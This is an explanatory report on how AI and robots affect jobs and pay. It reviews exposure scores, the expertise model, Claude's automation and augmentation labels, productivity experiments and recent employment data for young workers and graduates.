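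The old criterion on long reasoning now matters much less, but measurable results still matter a great deal. Large collections of labeled examples are also less necessary, because developers can start from a general language model and let it practice in a simulated office with an email inbox, a browser and other software, as long as they can check its work. This keeps credit authorizers near the top of the ranking and adds occupations that language-model scores largely miss, such as power plant operators and railroad conductors, who watch instruments and get quick feedback.

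In the invented example, if all analysis rose from 3.2 to 4.0 on the 2018-style rule, the graduates' average would rise to 3.92 and that of other workers to 3.60, changing the gradient from −0.16 to +0.32. If only half of the analysis had checkable answers and rose to 4.0, the gradient would still turn positive, at +0.08. A negative gradient from 2018 is therefore weak evidence about current AI, even for someone who accepts the rest of the rubric.

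### Robots and manual work

The dexterity criterion has held up better. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, February 2026) reviewed what robots could do without human control. Commercial robots already picked and moved a wide variety of warehouse items with more than 99 percent reliability. But a warehouse operator can arrange the building around the robot, which a plasterer's or cleaner's employer usually cannot do. Robots still did most other handling and assembly work only in the laboratory, and they typically took three to ten times as long as people. In the best attempt at assembling furniture, the robot positioned the planks and a person put in the screws.

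Household robots have nevertheless improved faster than some experts expected. Benjie Holson, who designed a set of 15 chores for robots, thought robots would need years to do them. Within months, a robot from the company Physical Intelligence had completed 11, including washing windows and spreading peanut butter, according to Scientific American. The company adapted a general robot model to the chores with extra training. Rivière and Denain put the robot's average success rate on these tasks at about 52 percent, which is impressive for a demonstration but far too low for a paid cleaner. They also found little evidence that most robots could transfer such skills to unfamiliar objects and places, though robots could already fold laundry and tidy up in homes they had not seen before.

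Language models may speed up this work. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which two teams of Anthropic employees without robotics expertise tried to make a robot dog carry out various tasks. The team with access to Claude completed more tasks and worked faster. Anthropic has also tested language models as supervisors of the software that controls a robot. Supervision still made the results slightly worse on tasks the software could already do, but the strongest models helped with tasks the software could not do alone.

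Sartor and colleagues estimated who would be affected if robots became much more versatile. They adapted Felten, Raj and Seamans's method, using a language model to rate how closely 16 robot capabilities, such as grasping and moving over rough ground, relate to the 52 O*NET abilities. Across 774 occupations, robot exposure fell steeply as required education rose, with a rank correlation of −0.71. The ranking of job families by robot exposure was almost the reverse of their ranking by the Felten score for language modeling (−0.93).

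Even for robots, exposure depends more on a job's tasks than on the degree. Airline pilots rank 14th for robot exposure, close to truck drivers, while telemarketers rank third from last, among university professors. Sartor and colleagues describe their scores as an upper bound because the scores don't account for cost, safety rules or what robots can do today.

A future rule that covered both language models and versatile robots could produce a negative gradient again. In the invented example, suppose robots raised manual work to 4.0 while half of the analysis stayed at 3.2 because nobody could check the results. Graduates would average 3.72 and other workers 3.96, a gradient of −0.24. If all three types of task reached 4.0, the gradient would be zero.

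## Augmentation, substitution and the value of expertise

Whether a worker gains or loses from a given level of exposure depends partly on whether customers buy more when the work gets cheaper. It also depends on how hard the remaining tasks are, since that determines who else could do the job. Both factors matter in assessing the common claim that AI mostly augments graduates and replaces everyone else.

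### Output per worker and demand

When a machine takes over some of a worker's tasks, the worker has more time for the rest, so output per worker rises. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), summarizing a 2015 article by the economist David Autor, suggests that people often overlook this benefit when they predict mass job losses.

Higher output per worker can still mean fewer workers. Suppose 100 tax preparers each work 40 hours a week, and each return takes 4 hours of data entry and 6 hours of advising the client, so together they finish 400 returns a week. Software then takes over the data entry at no cost. A return now takes 6 hours, 40 percent less than before, and competition cuts its price by the same percentage.

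What happens to employment depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. If hourly pay stays the same, the number of preparers needed is

N = 100 × 0.6^(1−ε)

| Elasticity of demand (ε) | Returns per week | Preparers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 516 | 77 |
| 1.0 | 667 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 861 | 129 |

Exposure is 40 percent of working time in every row, but employment falls by 23 percent in the first row and rises by 29 percent in the last. Demand for tax returns probably resembles the first row, because few people need more than one a year. Demand for software may be closer to the last, since many organizations would commission more programs if programming cost less.

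### The expertise model

The tax example assumes that the job needs the same skills as before. Autor and Thompson drop that assumption in the published version of *Expertise* (2025). They argue that the effect of automation depends on which tasks a machine removes as well as how many.

By expertise they mean knowledge or competence that a valuable task requires and most people lack. Crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but few people can do a controller's job. Median annual earnings were $36,370 for guards and $137,380 for controllers, according to the lecture slides of Autor and Thompson (2024), *Does automation replace experts or augment expertise?*

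A task that requires expertise in one job can be routine in another. Proofreading is among an editorial assistant's most skilled tasks but a minor one for a professor, as Autor and Thompson (2026) note in *Beyond Job Displacement*. Software that proofreads could therefore devalue the assistant's skills and free the professor for harder work.

The formal model makes the following assumptions:

- Expertise forms a single ladder. Workers can do any task at or below their own level and none above it.
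- Each worker must do all the tasks in the job that machines do not, so the hardest remaining task decides who can enter the occupation.
- Every occupation includes some generic tasks that any worker can do and no machine can.
- Once a machine can do a task, nobody needs expertise in it any longer.
- The elasticity of demand for each occupation's output is above 1, so higher productivity does not by itself reduce employment.
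- The total supply of workers and machines is fixed.

Suppose expertise runs from 0 to 1, with workers spread evenly along it, and an occupation's hardest task is at 0.6. Only the top 40 percent of workers qualify. Machines start with the easiest of the expert tasks and work upward. If they have reached level I, their share of the occupation's tasks is

α = I / [0.6 + θ(1 − 0.6)]

where θ sets the number of generic tasks. With θ = 1.5, as in the paper's own illustrations, the share rises from 25 percent at I = 0.3 to 45 percent at I = 0.54. Workers produce more and earn more, but the job is no easier to enter because the task at 0.6 still needs a person. When I reaches 0.6, the share is 50 percent and only generic tasks remain. Anyone can now do the job. New workers enter, and pay drops at once to the level of other generic work.

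A small increase in automation can thus turn a gain into a loss. Automation always raises total output in this model, but it never benefits everyone.

Machines don't always take over the easiest tasks first, so Autor and Thompson extend the argument to jobs that lose either their easiest or their hardest tasks.

| Tasks removed | Expertise the job still requires | Pay | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
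| Mostly inexpert | Rises | Rises | Flat or falls |
| Mostly expert | Falls | Flat or falls | Rises |

Pay and employment move in opposite directions because the change affects the supply of qualified people. In the usual account of automation, employers need less labor, so pay and employment both fall.

### Clerks, proofreaders and taxi drivers

Accounting clerks and inventory clerks both did a lot of routine work in 1980. Software took over filing and basic arithmetic from accounting clerks and left them with difficult reconciliations. Inventory clerks lost the harder part of their job, tracking stock and calculating prices, to computer systems and handheld scanners, and were left mostly with counting and stocking.

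Proofreaders once spent much of their time comparing a manuscript with the typeset proof. Digital proofs made that unnecessary, and proofreaders now work more like copy editors. London's taxi drivers had the opposite experience, because navigation apps give any driver much of the knowledge that taxi drivers had to learn. *Automation, New Work, & Human Expertise* (Autor, 2024) uses them as an example of "stranded" expertise.

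The next table shows changes between 1980 and 2018. The figures for clerks come from the published paper, which does not discuss taxi drivers. The other figures are the values plotted in Autor and Thompson's March 2026 lecture slides.

| Occupation | Tasks lost | Employment | Real hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | Mostly inexpert | −32% | +39% |
| Proofreaders | Mostly inexpert | −60% | +44% |
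| Inventory clerks | Mostly expert | +175% | −13% |
| Taxi drivers and chauffeurs | Mostly expert | +249% | +16% |
| Other occupations, from the slides | | +49% | +20% |

Taxi drivers fit the model less well than the others. Their real pay rose slightly less than other workers' pay. Most of the growth in their numbers came after 2000, when employment rose by 149 percent. (The slides give 209 percent, which is the difference in percentage points.) Wladawsky-Berger points out that Uber and similar services also contributed by letting people drive without a taxi medallion or a chauffeur's license, so many would probably have entered the trade even without navigation apps.

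The accounting clerks' figures may instead reflect a limit on how much bookkeeping businesses need, as in the first row of the tax example. Autor and Thompson accept this as a plausible alternative. The growth of accounting firms that the National Academies reported is consistent with the fall in clerks' jobs, since many clerks work outside these firms.

The expertise an occupation requires can also both rise and fall over time. Warehouse jobs came to require much less expertise when workers began using computer instructions to find out what to fetch. If robots now take over the fetching, the remaining jobs may become more technical, better paid and scarcer.

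### Evidence from 303 occupations

Autor and Thompson tested the model on 303 US occupations. They compared task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to find which tasks each occupation had lost or gained. They measured the expertise each task requires by the words in its description, because they reasoned that specialists develop specialized vocabulary. For proofreaders, correcting the errors scored higher (−0.09) than placing the proof beside the copy (−6.24).

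The method avoids asking raters about jobs they have never done, but it gives odd results. Dental assistants score higher than computer scientists, and executives score too low because their tasks have vague descriptions such as "improve efficiency."

An increase in required expertise of 0.1 standard deviations per decade was associated with about 1.8 percent more pay and 5 percent less employment per decade. These estimates compare occupations in the same broad group and hold the number of tasks constant. Separately, a 10 percent increase in the number of tasks was associated with about 3 percent higher pay and 14 percent more employment.

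The direction of these effects matches the model, but they predict little about any one occupation. Changes in expertise alone accounted for about 4 percent of the variation in pay changes and 2 percent in employment changes. Average pay may have risen because the same people got raises or because less skilled workers left, and the data are not precise enough to separate the two explanations.

A stricter test used only the routine tasks that each occupation had in 1977. Accounting clerks and payroll clerks ranked close together in pay in 1980, at the 28th and 33rd percentiles. Removing every routine task would have raised required expertise by about 2 standard deviations for accounting clerks and lowered it by about 2 for payroll clerks. Across occupations, this hypothetical change in expertise predicted pay well, but it predicted employment only after Autor and Thompson excluded four occupations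 whose employment had collapsed, including telephone operators and textile machine operators.

Those exclusions matter for AI because the model assumes that every job keeps some tasks no machine can do, and in the four occupations that assumption nearly failed. If AI learns to do nearly all of a job, the expertise needed for the few remaining tasks may not protect many workers.

Steele and Cruz describe some early evidence from a 2026 study by Klein Teeselink and Carey of job postings in 39 countries. In the two and a half years after ChatGPT's launch, wages rose slightly in jobs where the lower-skill tasks were the exposed ones, as the expertise model predicts.

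Having a degree does not determine whether a worker's occupation scores high or low on expertise. In 1980, the average expertise score of workers' occupations was 0.22 for people with a four-year degree and −0.07 for those with only a high school diploma. That gap of 0.29 standard deviations is small compared with the differences between individual occupations. Electricians score 0.91 and social workers 0.09, although social workers are much more likely to have a degree.

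AI may not leave graduates with their most expert tasks. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that the tasks people bring to Claude tend to need more education than tasks in the wider economy. If workers handed over all of those tasks, the average remaining task would need less education. But this is an average across jobs. A professor might give Claude only the proofreading, while a junior programmer might give it the most skilled part of the job.

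### Automation and augmentation in chats with Claude

Anthropic sorts conversations with Claude into five patterns of use, two of which it counts as automation and three as augmentation.

| Label | Pattern | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | Directive | The user hands over a whole task with little further interaction |
| Automation | Feedback loop | Claude completes the task, guided by feedback such as error messages |
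| Augmentation | Task iteration | The user and Claude refine the work together |
| Augmentation | Learning | The user asks for knowledge or an explanation |
| Augmentation | Validation | The user asks Claude to check or improve existing work |

Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) gives a request to translate something into French as an example of automation and a request to write a report together as an example of augmentation. Claude itself assigns these labels from transcripts.

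Use on the Claude website is split almost evenly between augmentation and automation. According to Axios, augmentation made up 52 percent of work use in the latest data, down from 57 percent a year earlier. PPC Land reports that augmentation's share was 53 percent by February 2026. Anthropic (2026) also found a slight increase in traffic from businesses that connect Claude to their own software. These changes are too small to show a clear shift toward either automation or augmentation.

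### The two labels, pay and schooling

In *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks*, a working paper for the Washington research organization Equitable Growth, Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns (2025) related these labels to pay. They measured an occupation's exposure by the share of Claude conversations that matched its tasks, giving more weight to tasks that workers do often. They then linked 415 occupations to the 2024 Current Population Survey, a US household survey.

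After adjusting for workers' characteristics and job content, they report that a 1 percent increase in total exposure was associated with 0.5 percent higher hourly pay. When they separated the two types of exposure, automation was associated with 2.3 percent lower pay and augmentation with 2.5 percent higher pay.

The signs of these estimates are more believable than their sizes, and the units may be wrong. Taken literally, the estimates imply that doubling an occupation's automation exposure while its augmentation exposure stayed the same would multiply pay by 2^(−2.3), or about 0.2, which is an implausible 80 percent cut. The study also describes the 0.5 percent effect as small, which would be odd if doubling exposure went with about 40 percent higher pay.

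The two types of exposure are also hard to separate, because most occupations have similar amounts of both. If a and g are the logarithms of automation and augmentation exposure, the estimate can be rewritten as

−2.3a + 2.5g = 2.4(g − a) + 0.1(g + a)

Nearly all of the effect comes from the first term, which depends on the ratio of augmentation to automation, so the result mainly means that better-paid occupations have a higher ratio. The ten occupations where augmentation most exceeded automation paid an average of $55 an hour, compared with $33 in the ten where automation exceeded augmentation.

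This pattern gives some support to the claim that AI augments graduates, since the high-augmentation occupations include college teachers and software developers. But the study relates schooling only to total exposure. It placed 30 percent of workers with at least a bachelor's degree in its high-exposure group, without reporting how much of their exposure was augmentation.

The occupation figures may also reflect who uses Claude. College teaching accounts for 20 percent of all exposure in the data, partly because the category combines 37 detailed occupations. Students' coursework may count as augmentation of professors' work, which is a problem in Fan's data too. Since all the pay data come from one year, well-paid work may just involve more back-and-forth, without AI having raised anyone's pay.

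### From a conversation to an employer's decision

The labels describe how a chat proceeds, not what an employer does afterward. If a manager drafts a report with Claude, revising it over many turns, instead of giving it to an analyst, Anthropic would label the chat augmentation, but the analyst has lost the work. If a lawyer asks Claude to translate a letter, the label is automation, even though the lawyer may simply have gained a useful service. Steele and Cruz quote Agrawal and colleagues, who make the same point: "One worker's automation is another's augmentation."

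Augmentation and substitution also tend to be possible in the same jobs. In the 2024 journal version of their study, excerpted in Autor and Thompson's 2024 slides, Eloundou and colleagues asked GPT-4 how much of each task AI could complete without human help. These automation scores accounted for 56 percent of the variation in exposure between tasks. The team concluded that occupations at greater risk of automation may also have more potential for augmentation. Nobody checked these scores against human ratings, and GPT-4 is now far behind current models. Still, the overlap makes it difficult to predict which occupations AI will augment and which it will replace.

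Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in its June report that it had lacked information about Claude's effects outside user sessions, and began surveying users to collect it. The labels could still be useful if they predicted what happens to jobs, which has to be checked against employment data.

Interviews with employers provide more direct evidence. For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (November 2026), which shares its title with the earlier study of generative AI, Wilmers, Massenkoff and McCrory interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees reported few layoffs but reduced hiring, and the most valuable uses often involved reorganizing jobs. A company can therefore augment its current employees while hiring fewer new ones. Chat records cannot show this drop in hiring because they do not include the people a company never hired.

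Anthropic's workforce shows a similar pattern. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that as AI agents spread, the company produced more code per person and closed more sales per representative, while junior positions became a smaller share of its technical hiring. An AI developer is an unusual employer and has an interest in showing that its product works, but the decline in the junior share does not make the product look good.

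### Exposure adjusted for complementarity

A different approach is to estimate from the job itself whether AI is likely to help or replace the worker. *Labor Market Exposure to AI* (Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues, 2023), a working paper for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), does this by adding an index of complementarity to the exposure score of Felten, Raj and Seamans. Complementarity here means how likely AI is to support a worker who stays in charge.

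The complementarity index uses O*NET data on working conditions and preparation. A job scores higher if it involves speaking with people face to face, responsibility for others' health, decisions with serious consequences or less structured work. Jobs that need more education and training, as measured by O*NET job zones, also score higher. Judges and clerical workers both have high exposure, for example, but judges have much higher complementarity because societies are unlikely to let software pass sentence unsupervised.

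The adjusted score is

C = A × [1 − (θ − θ_min)]

where A is exposure, θ is the occupation's complementarity and θ_min is the lowest value in any occupation. (This θ has nothing to do with the one in the expertise model.) The more complementary the job, the more the formula reduces its exposure.

The following invented figures show what this can do to an education gradient, with θ_min set at 0.40.

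| Group | Exposure (A) | Complementarity (θ) | Adjusted exposure (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Other workers | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The gap shrinks from 0.25 to about 0.10. A stronger adjustment could reverse it.

Pizzinelli and colleagues applied the method to workers in the United States, the United Kingdom, Brazil, Colombia, India and South Africa. More educated workers were more exposed in both high-complementarity and low-complementarity occupations. High earners were especially likely to have both high exposure and high complementarity. The adjustment therefore makes graduates' exposure look less threatening, but many still work in exposed jobs with little protection.

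Part of this result is built into the index. Because the job zone raises complementarity, two jobs with the same working conditions get different adjusted scores if only one requires a degree. The index also treats jobs as more protected when errors have serious consequences. This is reasonable where the law requires a human decision, but in other jobs employers may give up human control once software makes fewer mistakes. The adjustment is better evidence of which jobs society currently reserves for people than of which workers AI will make more productive.

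### Who gains most from AI assistance

If AI mainly complemented expertise, the most skilled workers would gain most from using it. Several early experiments found the opposite.

Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, gave short writing assignments to 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, consultants and managers. Everyone did the first assignment without help, and a random half received access to ChatGPT for the second. Access cut the average time by 40 percent and raised quality, as judged by other professionals, by 18 percent. Those who had done poorly on the first assignment gained most, so the differences between participants shrank.

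Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,179 customer support agents in *Generative AI at Work*. An AI assistant suggested replies during live chats, and the company introduced it to different agents at different times, which let the researchers compare agents with and without it. Problems solved per hour rose by 14 percent on average and by 34 percent among new and less skilled agents, but hardly changed among the most experienced. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no assistant. The version published in 2025 reports an average gain of 15 percent and a small decline in quality among the best agents.

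The assistant had learned from past conversations which replies worked, so it probably passed on some of the best agents' methods to everyone else. In the expertise model, this augments beginners and makes veterans' knowledge less scarce. A company that requires less experience can hire from a larger pool, and veterans may eventually lose part of their pay advantage. The experiment measured productivity, so it cannot show whether that advantage shrank.

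In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On tasks that GPT-4 could do well, consultants with access to it worked about 25 percent faster, and the quality of their work was about 40 percent higher. Performance rose by 43 percent among consultants who had scored below average beforehand and by 17 percent among the rest. But on a problem chosen because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer.

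Research on programming has found similar results. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2024) combined three randomized trials covering 4,867 software developers. Access to an AI coding assistant raised the number of completed tasks by about 26 percent, and less experienced developers gained more.

Beginners do not always benefit from generative AI. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2023) gave randomly chosen small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser. The study of 640 owners found no average effect on performance. Those whose businesses were already doing well gained about 15 percent, while those who were struggling did about 8 percent worse. A customer support agent can copy a good reply, but a business owner has to decide which advice to follow, and one with poor judgment can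 fail to benefit from good advice.

This difference matters more now that AI agents carry out long tasks on their own. By August 2026, interactive agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even employees in nontechnical jobs would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Wilmers and colleagues found that hiring managers were putting more weight on autonomy and judgment and less on technical knowledge and implementation. Experience with AI also helps, and PPC Land reports that long-standing Claude users succeed more often. An assistant that suggests the next sentence mostly helps people who would not have thought of it, but a team of agents may be most helpful to people who can tell good work from bad.

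The results since 2023 therefore mostly limit the early finding rather than overturn it. AI tends to narrow gaps when it supplies a skill the user lacks and the user can accept its answer unchanged. It may widen them when the user has to choose the task or catch its mistakes.

None of these experiments directly tests the claim about graduates, because they compare people doing the same job. All of Noy and Zhang's participants had been to college, and Boston Consulting Group recruits from selective universities. When a weaker consultant catches up with a stronger one, the gap between two graduates narrows, but this doesn't help a warehouse worker.

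AI would narrow the gap between education groups only if it let people without degrees do work that now requires a degree. Autor (2024), in *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*, argues that it could, by helping workers with some relevant training take on tasks now reserved for doctors, lawyers and other elite professionals. Employers and licensing boards would also have to accept these workers. More people could then enter well-paid occupations, and some graduates already there would face more competition even though AI had made them more productive.

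## What has happened to employment and pay

Exposure scores help locate automation risk only if people in high-scoring jobs later do worse than others. Up to 2020, no single score predicted unemployment well. Since late 2022, employment of young Americans in the jobs most exposed to language models has lagged well behind their employment in other jobs. Economists disagree about when this gap began and how much of it AI has caused.

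### The scores as predictors of unemployment

Frey and Osborne forecast that bookkeeping was almost certain to be automated, but employment in accounting and bookkeeping services kept growing. This well-known miss is only one of 702 forecasts, so it proves little, especially since they set no firm date. A fair test would cover many occupations and measure something closer to job loss, because an occupation can grow while some of its workers lose their jobs to others with newer skills.

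Frank, Ahn and Moro (2023), in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, ran such a test on state unemployment insurance records from 2010 to 2020. They defined unemployment risk as the probability that a worker in a given occupation, state and month was receiving benefits, then calculated how much of the variation in this risk each score accounted for.

| Predictor | Share of variation in unemployment risk |
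|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne's probability | 0.1% |
| Computer use on the job | 1.3% |
| College share | 1.8% |
| Median of five newer scores (SML, an early Felten score and Webb's three) | 2.7% |
| Arntz and colleagues' probability, a response to Frey and Osborne | 10.7% |
| All the scores in one model | 29.1% |

With the other scores held constant, occupations with higher scores for suitability for machine learning (SML) had slightly lower unemployment risk, the opposite of the expected relationship. This is weak evidence against the SML score, because the data begin eight years before its publication and cover a decade in which few employers used machine learning. The test measures the scores' fit to past data rather than their ability to forecast.

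The combined model did much better. Skills, college share, state and date together accounted for 57.9 percent of the variation, and adding the exposure scores raised this to 76.2 percent. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), a review of the field, reports nearly the same figures from a later version of the study and warns policymakers against relying on any one score.

That warning is sensible, but the improvement is less impressive than it looks. The unemployment records use only 22 broad occupation groups, so most of the 140,274 observations are of the same groups in different states and months. With eleven scores, a model can fit almost any lasting difference among 22 groups, including those unrelated to technology, such as winter layoffs in construction. Frank, Ahn and Moro also tested the model on observations they had held back, but these probably came from the same groups.

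### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most discussed evidence since ChatGPT's release comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) sorted occupations into fifths by GPT-4's β exposure scores and tracked employment at firms that used ADP throughout the study period. They found a 16 percent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, after accounting for shocks that hit whole firms.

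In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) extended the data to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed fifths had fallen by about 11 percent since November 2022, while employment of the same age group in the other three fifths had grown by about 10 percent. The shortfall is

1 − 0.89 / 1.10 = 0.19

Exposed jobs employed 19 percent fewer young workers than they would have if they had kept pace with other jobs. Older workers showed no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample grew by 6 percent, and by 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of jobs, so there was no sign of mass job loss.

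The 19 percent figure comes from a comparison without controls, which gave 15 percent in July 2025. It is not comparable with the earlier 16 percent, which measures something different. Estimates that compare jobs within the same firm have weakened since Brynjolfsson and colleagues improved how they match job titles to occupations. They now show a relative decline of about 7 percent in the most exposed fifth and 11 percent in the next. Under the stricter sample rules of the original August 2025 version, the estimate for the most exposed fifth is about 5 percent and no longer statistically significant. Some of the 19 percent may therefore come from slow growth at firms that employ many young people in exposed jobs.

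Employers adjusted by hiring less. Young workers in exposed jobs did not leave or lose their jobs more often than before. The decline was also concentrated in occupations where people use Claude to automate tasks. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less for each additional standard deviation of automated use. Augmented use made no clear difference to this age group and was associated with slightly higher employment among workers over 40.

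The result barely changes when a different exposure score is used. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth fell by 10 to 13 percent under five alternative scores, including suitability for machine learning (SML). SML falls slightly with pay, while the language-model scores rise with education, so the decline is unlikely to be confined to graduate jobs.

The size of the decline may be particular to ADP's clients. In the American Community Survey, which covers the whole country, young workers' employment grew 2.2 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed from 2022 to 2024, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap in the ADP data was 13.2 points. The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points. They differ most in education, health care and public administration, where exposed jobs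 grew much faster than unexposed ones in the survey but slightly slower at ADP's clients. These sectors employ a quarter of young workers nationally but only about 16 percent of those in the ADP sample, so young people may have found exposed jobs at employers outside the sample. Changes to the survey's population weights in 2024 may also explain some of the discrepancy.

Government records support the direction of the result. In *You're (not) Hired* (2026), Lee Tucker of the Census Bureau compared industries within states instead of occupations. Employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 percent in the most exposed fifth of industries over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's launch, mainly because employers hired fewer of them.

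### Jobs with many graduates and jobs with few

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also grouped occupations by the share of workers with a college degree. Where more than 70 percent had one, employment fell overall, and exposure made relatively little difference. Where fewer than 30 percent did, employment rose overall but fell in the most exposed jobs. The gap between exposed and unexposed jobs in this second group extended to workers as old as 30. In the 2025 version of the paper it had extended to age 40, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggested that experience may give less protection to workers without degrees.

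Exposure to language models seems to matter even among jobs that need little schooling, though those jobs are less exposed on average. The most exposed occupations include customer service representatives, receptionists, bank tellers and office clerks, few of whom need a degree. The least exposed include cleaners, warehouse laborers and home health aides. An average for workers without a degree combines both clerical jobs that are shrinking for young people and manual and care jobs that are growing.

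College share also has a large effect on the main estimate. The table gives the percentage-point difference in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths for workers aged 22 to 25.

| Characteristics of the occupation held constant | Firms in the data since 2018 | Firms in the data since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
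| Remote work in job postings | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| College share | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Holding college share constant halves the estimate in one sample and cuts it by more than two-thirds in the other. None of the four estimates that control for college share is significant at the 5 percent level.

Young people in graduate jobs may have struggled for reasons unrelated to AI, such as learning lost during the pandemic, in which case the smaller estimates, which control for college share, are better. Or AI may replace the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case that control removes part of AI's effect. These explanations are hard to distinguish because there is no large group of unexposed graduate jobs to compare with the exposed ones. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has a college share above 35 percent.

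Employment in AI-exposed occupations has grown more for men than for women. *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations* (Nicole Smith, Pew Research Center, 2026) compares employment in 2017–19 with employment between January 2023 and June 2026.

| AI exposure score | Change in men's employment | Change in women's employment | Change in total employment |
|---|---|---|---|
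| 0 | −4.9% | −0.1% | −2.6% |
| 3.5 | +17.8% | +0.5% | +9.3% |

Each additional point of exposure was associated with about 6.5 percentage points more growth for men but 0.2 points more for women. Workers without a bachelor's degree accounted for much of this gap, probably because exposed women without degrees more often do clerical work, while exposed men without degrees work in a wider range of jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found steeper average declines for young women than for young men.

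Pew found that exposed jobs grew faster than unexposed ones when men and women are counted together. This is consistent with the payroll data, which show a decline only among the youngest workers. Pew's comparison also starts before the pandemic, so some of the growth probably came before language models were widely used.

### Graduates of exposed majors

Studies of occupations can lose track of a graduate who never gets a job in the intended field. Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026), in *Graduating Into Disruption*, avoid this by starting from the major. Their measure of a major's exposure is an average over the occupations that its recent graduates entered before language models spread:

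E = s₁e₁ + s₂e₂ + … + sₙeₙ

Here, s is the share of the major's graduates in an occupation, and e is that occupation's exposure. If 60 percent of a major's graduates became programmers with a score of 0.8 and 40 percent became teachers with a score of 0.4, the major would score 0.64. The score stays fixed, so a major's exposure does not fall when its graduates can no longer find programming jobs.

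*Graduating into Disruption* linked graduation records to earnings records and compared successive graduating classes, with 2022 as the base year. In the most exposed tenth of majors, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and initial earnings by 13 percent, according to the Census Bureau's summary of the paper. Part of the drop in earnings came from graduates taking jobs in lower-paying sectors. They moved away from information and professional services and toward shops, hotels and restaurants, according to a passage from the paper quoted in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market* (Hill, 2026). The differences shrank as graduates gained experience, and more of them switched jobs than in earlier classes, but the most exposed did not fully catch up during the study.

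These results compare graduates with one another, so they show which graduates fared worse but not whether the education gradient in employment has changed. If every major had lost the same amount, the estimated effect would be zero. If only the most exposed majors had done worse, graduates as a whole could still have done better than people without degrees.

The cause is uncertain too. Hill points out that the most exposed graduates' earnings were already weakening before ChatGPT, and that the study cannot separate the effect of AI from that of the slump in technology hiring. Still, Hill considers the study some of the strongest evidence yet that AI is adding to graduates' difficulties. Tucker Smith of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas (2026) similarly concludes, in *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates*, that generative AI has reduced demand for jobs whose tasks it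 can do more efficiently than people can.

### Why graduate unemployment has not jumped

If AI were shutting graduates out of work, their unemployment rate should have risen. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the Current Population Survey to look for a rise in June, July and August 2026. They studied people aged 22 to 25 who have left school and whose highest degree is a bachelor's. Most of them look for a first job in summer, when their unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year.

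Fairlie and Wu found no spike in young graduates' unemployment compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or young people without a degree. The official rate omits people who want a job but are not actively looking. When Fairlie and Wu included them, the rate was nearly two percentage points higher, but it still did not rise significantly in 2026.

This is the most direct evidence on education groups, because it compares people with and without degrees. But the survey may be too small to detect a modest change. Suppose it reached 2,000 recent graduates each summer and 7 percent of them were unemployed. The standard error for one summer would be √(0.07 × 0.93 / 2,000), or 0.57 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between one summer and the average of four earlier summers would be 0.57 × √1.25, or 0.64 points, so a rise of less than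 about 1.3 points would not be statistically significant. Also, if AI had already reduced graduate hiring in 2023 or 2024, the earlier summers would include some of that effect, and 2026 would look normal by comparison.

Even without these problems, the unemployment rate can stay stable while exposed jobs decline sharply. In the ADP data for November 2022, 57 of every 100 young workers were in the two most exposed fifths. An 11 percent fall leaves about 51 in those jobs, and 10 percent growth raises the number in other jobs from 43 to about 47, so the total drops only from 100 to 98. A young person who takes an unexposed job instead of an exposed one also widens the gap between the two groups, by lowering employment in one and raising it in the other.

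The studies differ in how they would count a computer science graduate who cannot find a programming job and goes straight to full-time work in a shop, as the following table shows.

| Study | Outcome measured | How this graduate counts |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Young workers employed in exposed jobs | One fewer in exposed jobs, one more elsewhere |
| Orr and colleagues | Employment and earnings after graduation | Employed, with low earnings |
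| Fairlie and Wu | Unemployment among recent graduates | Employed |

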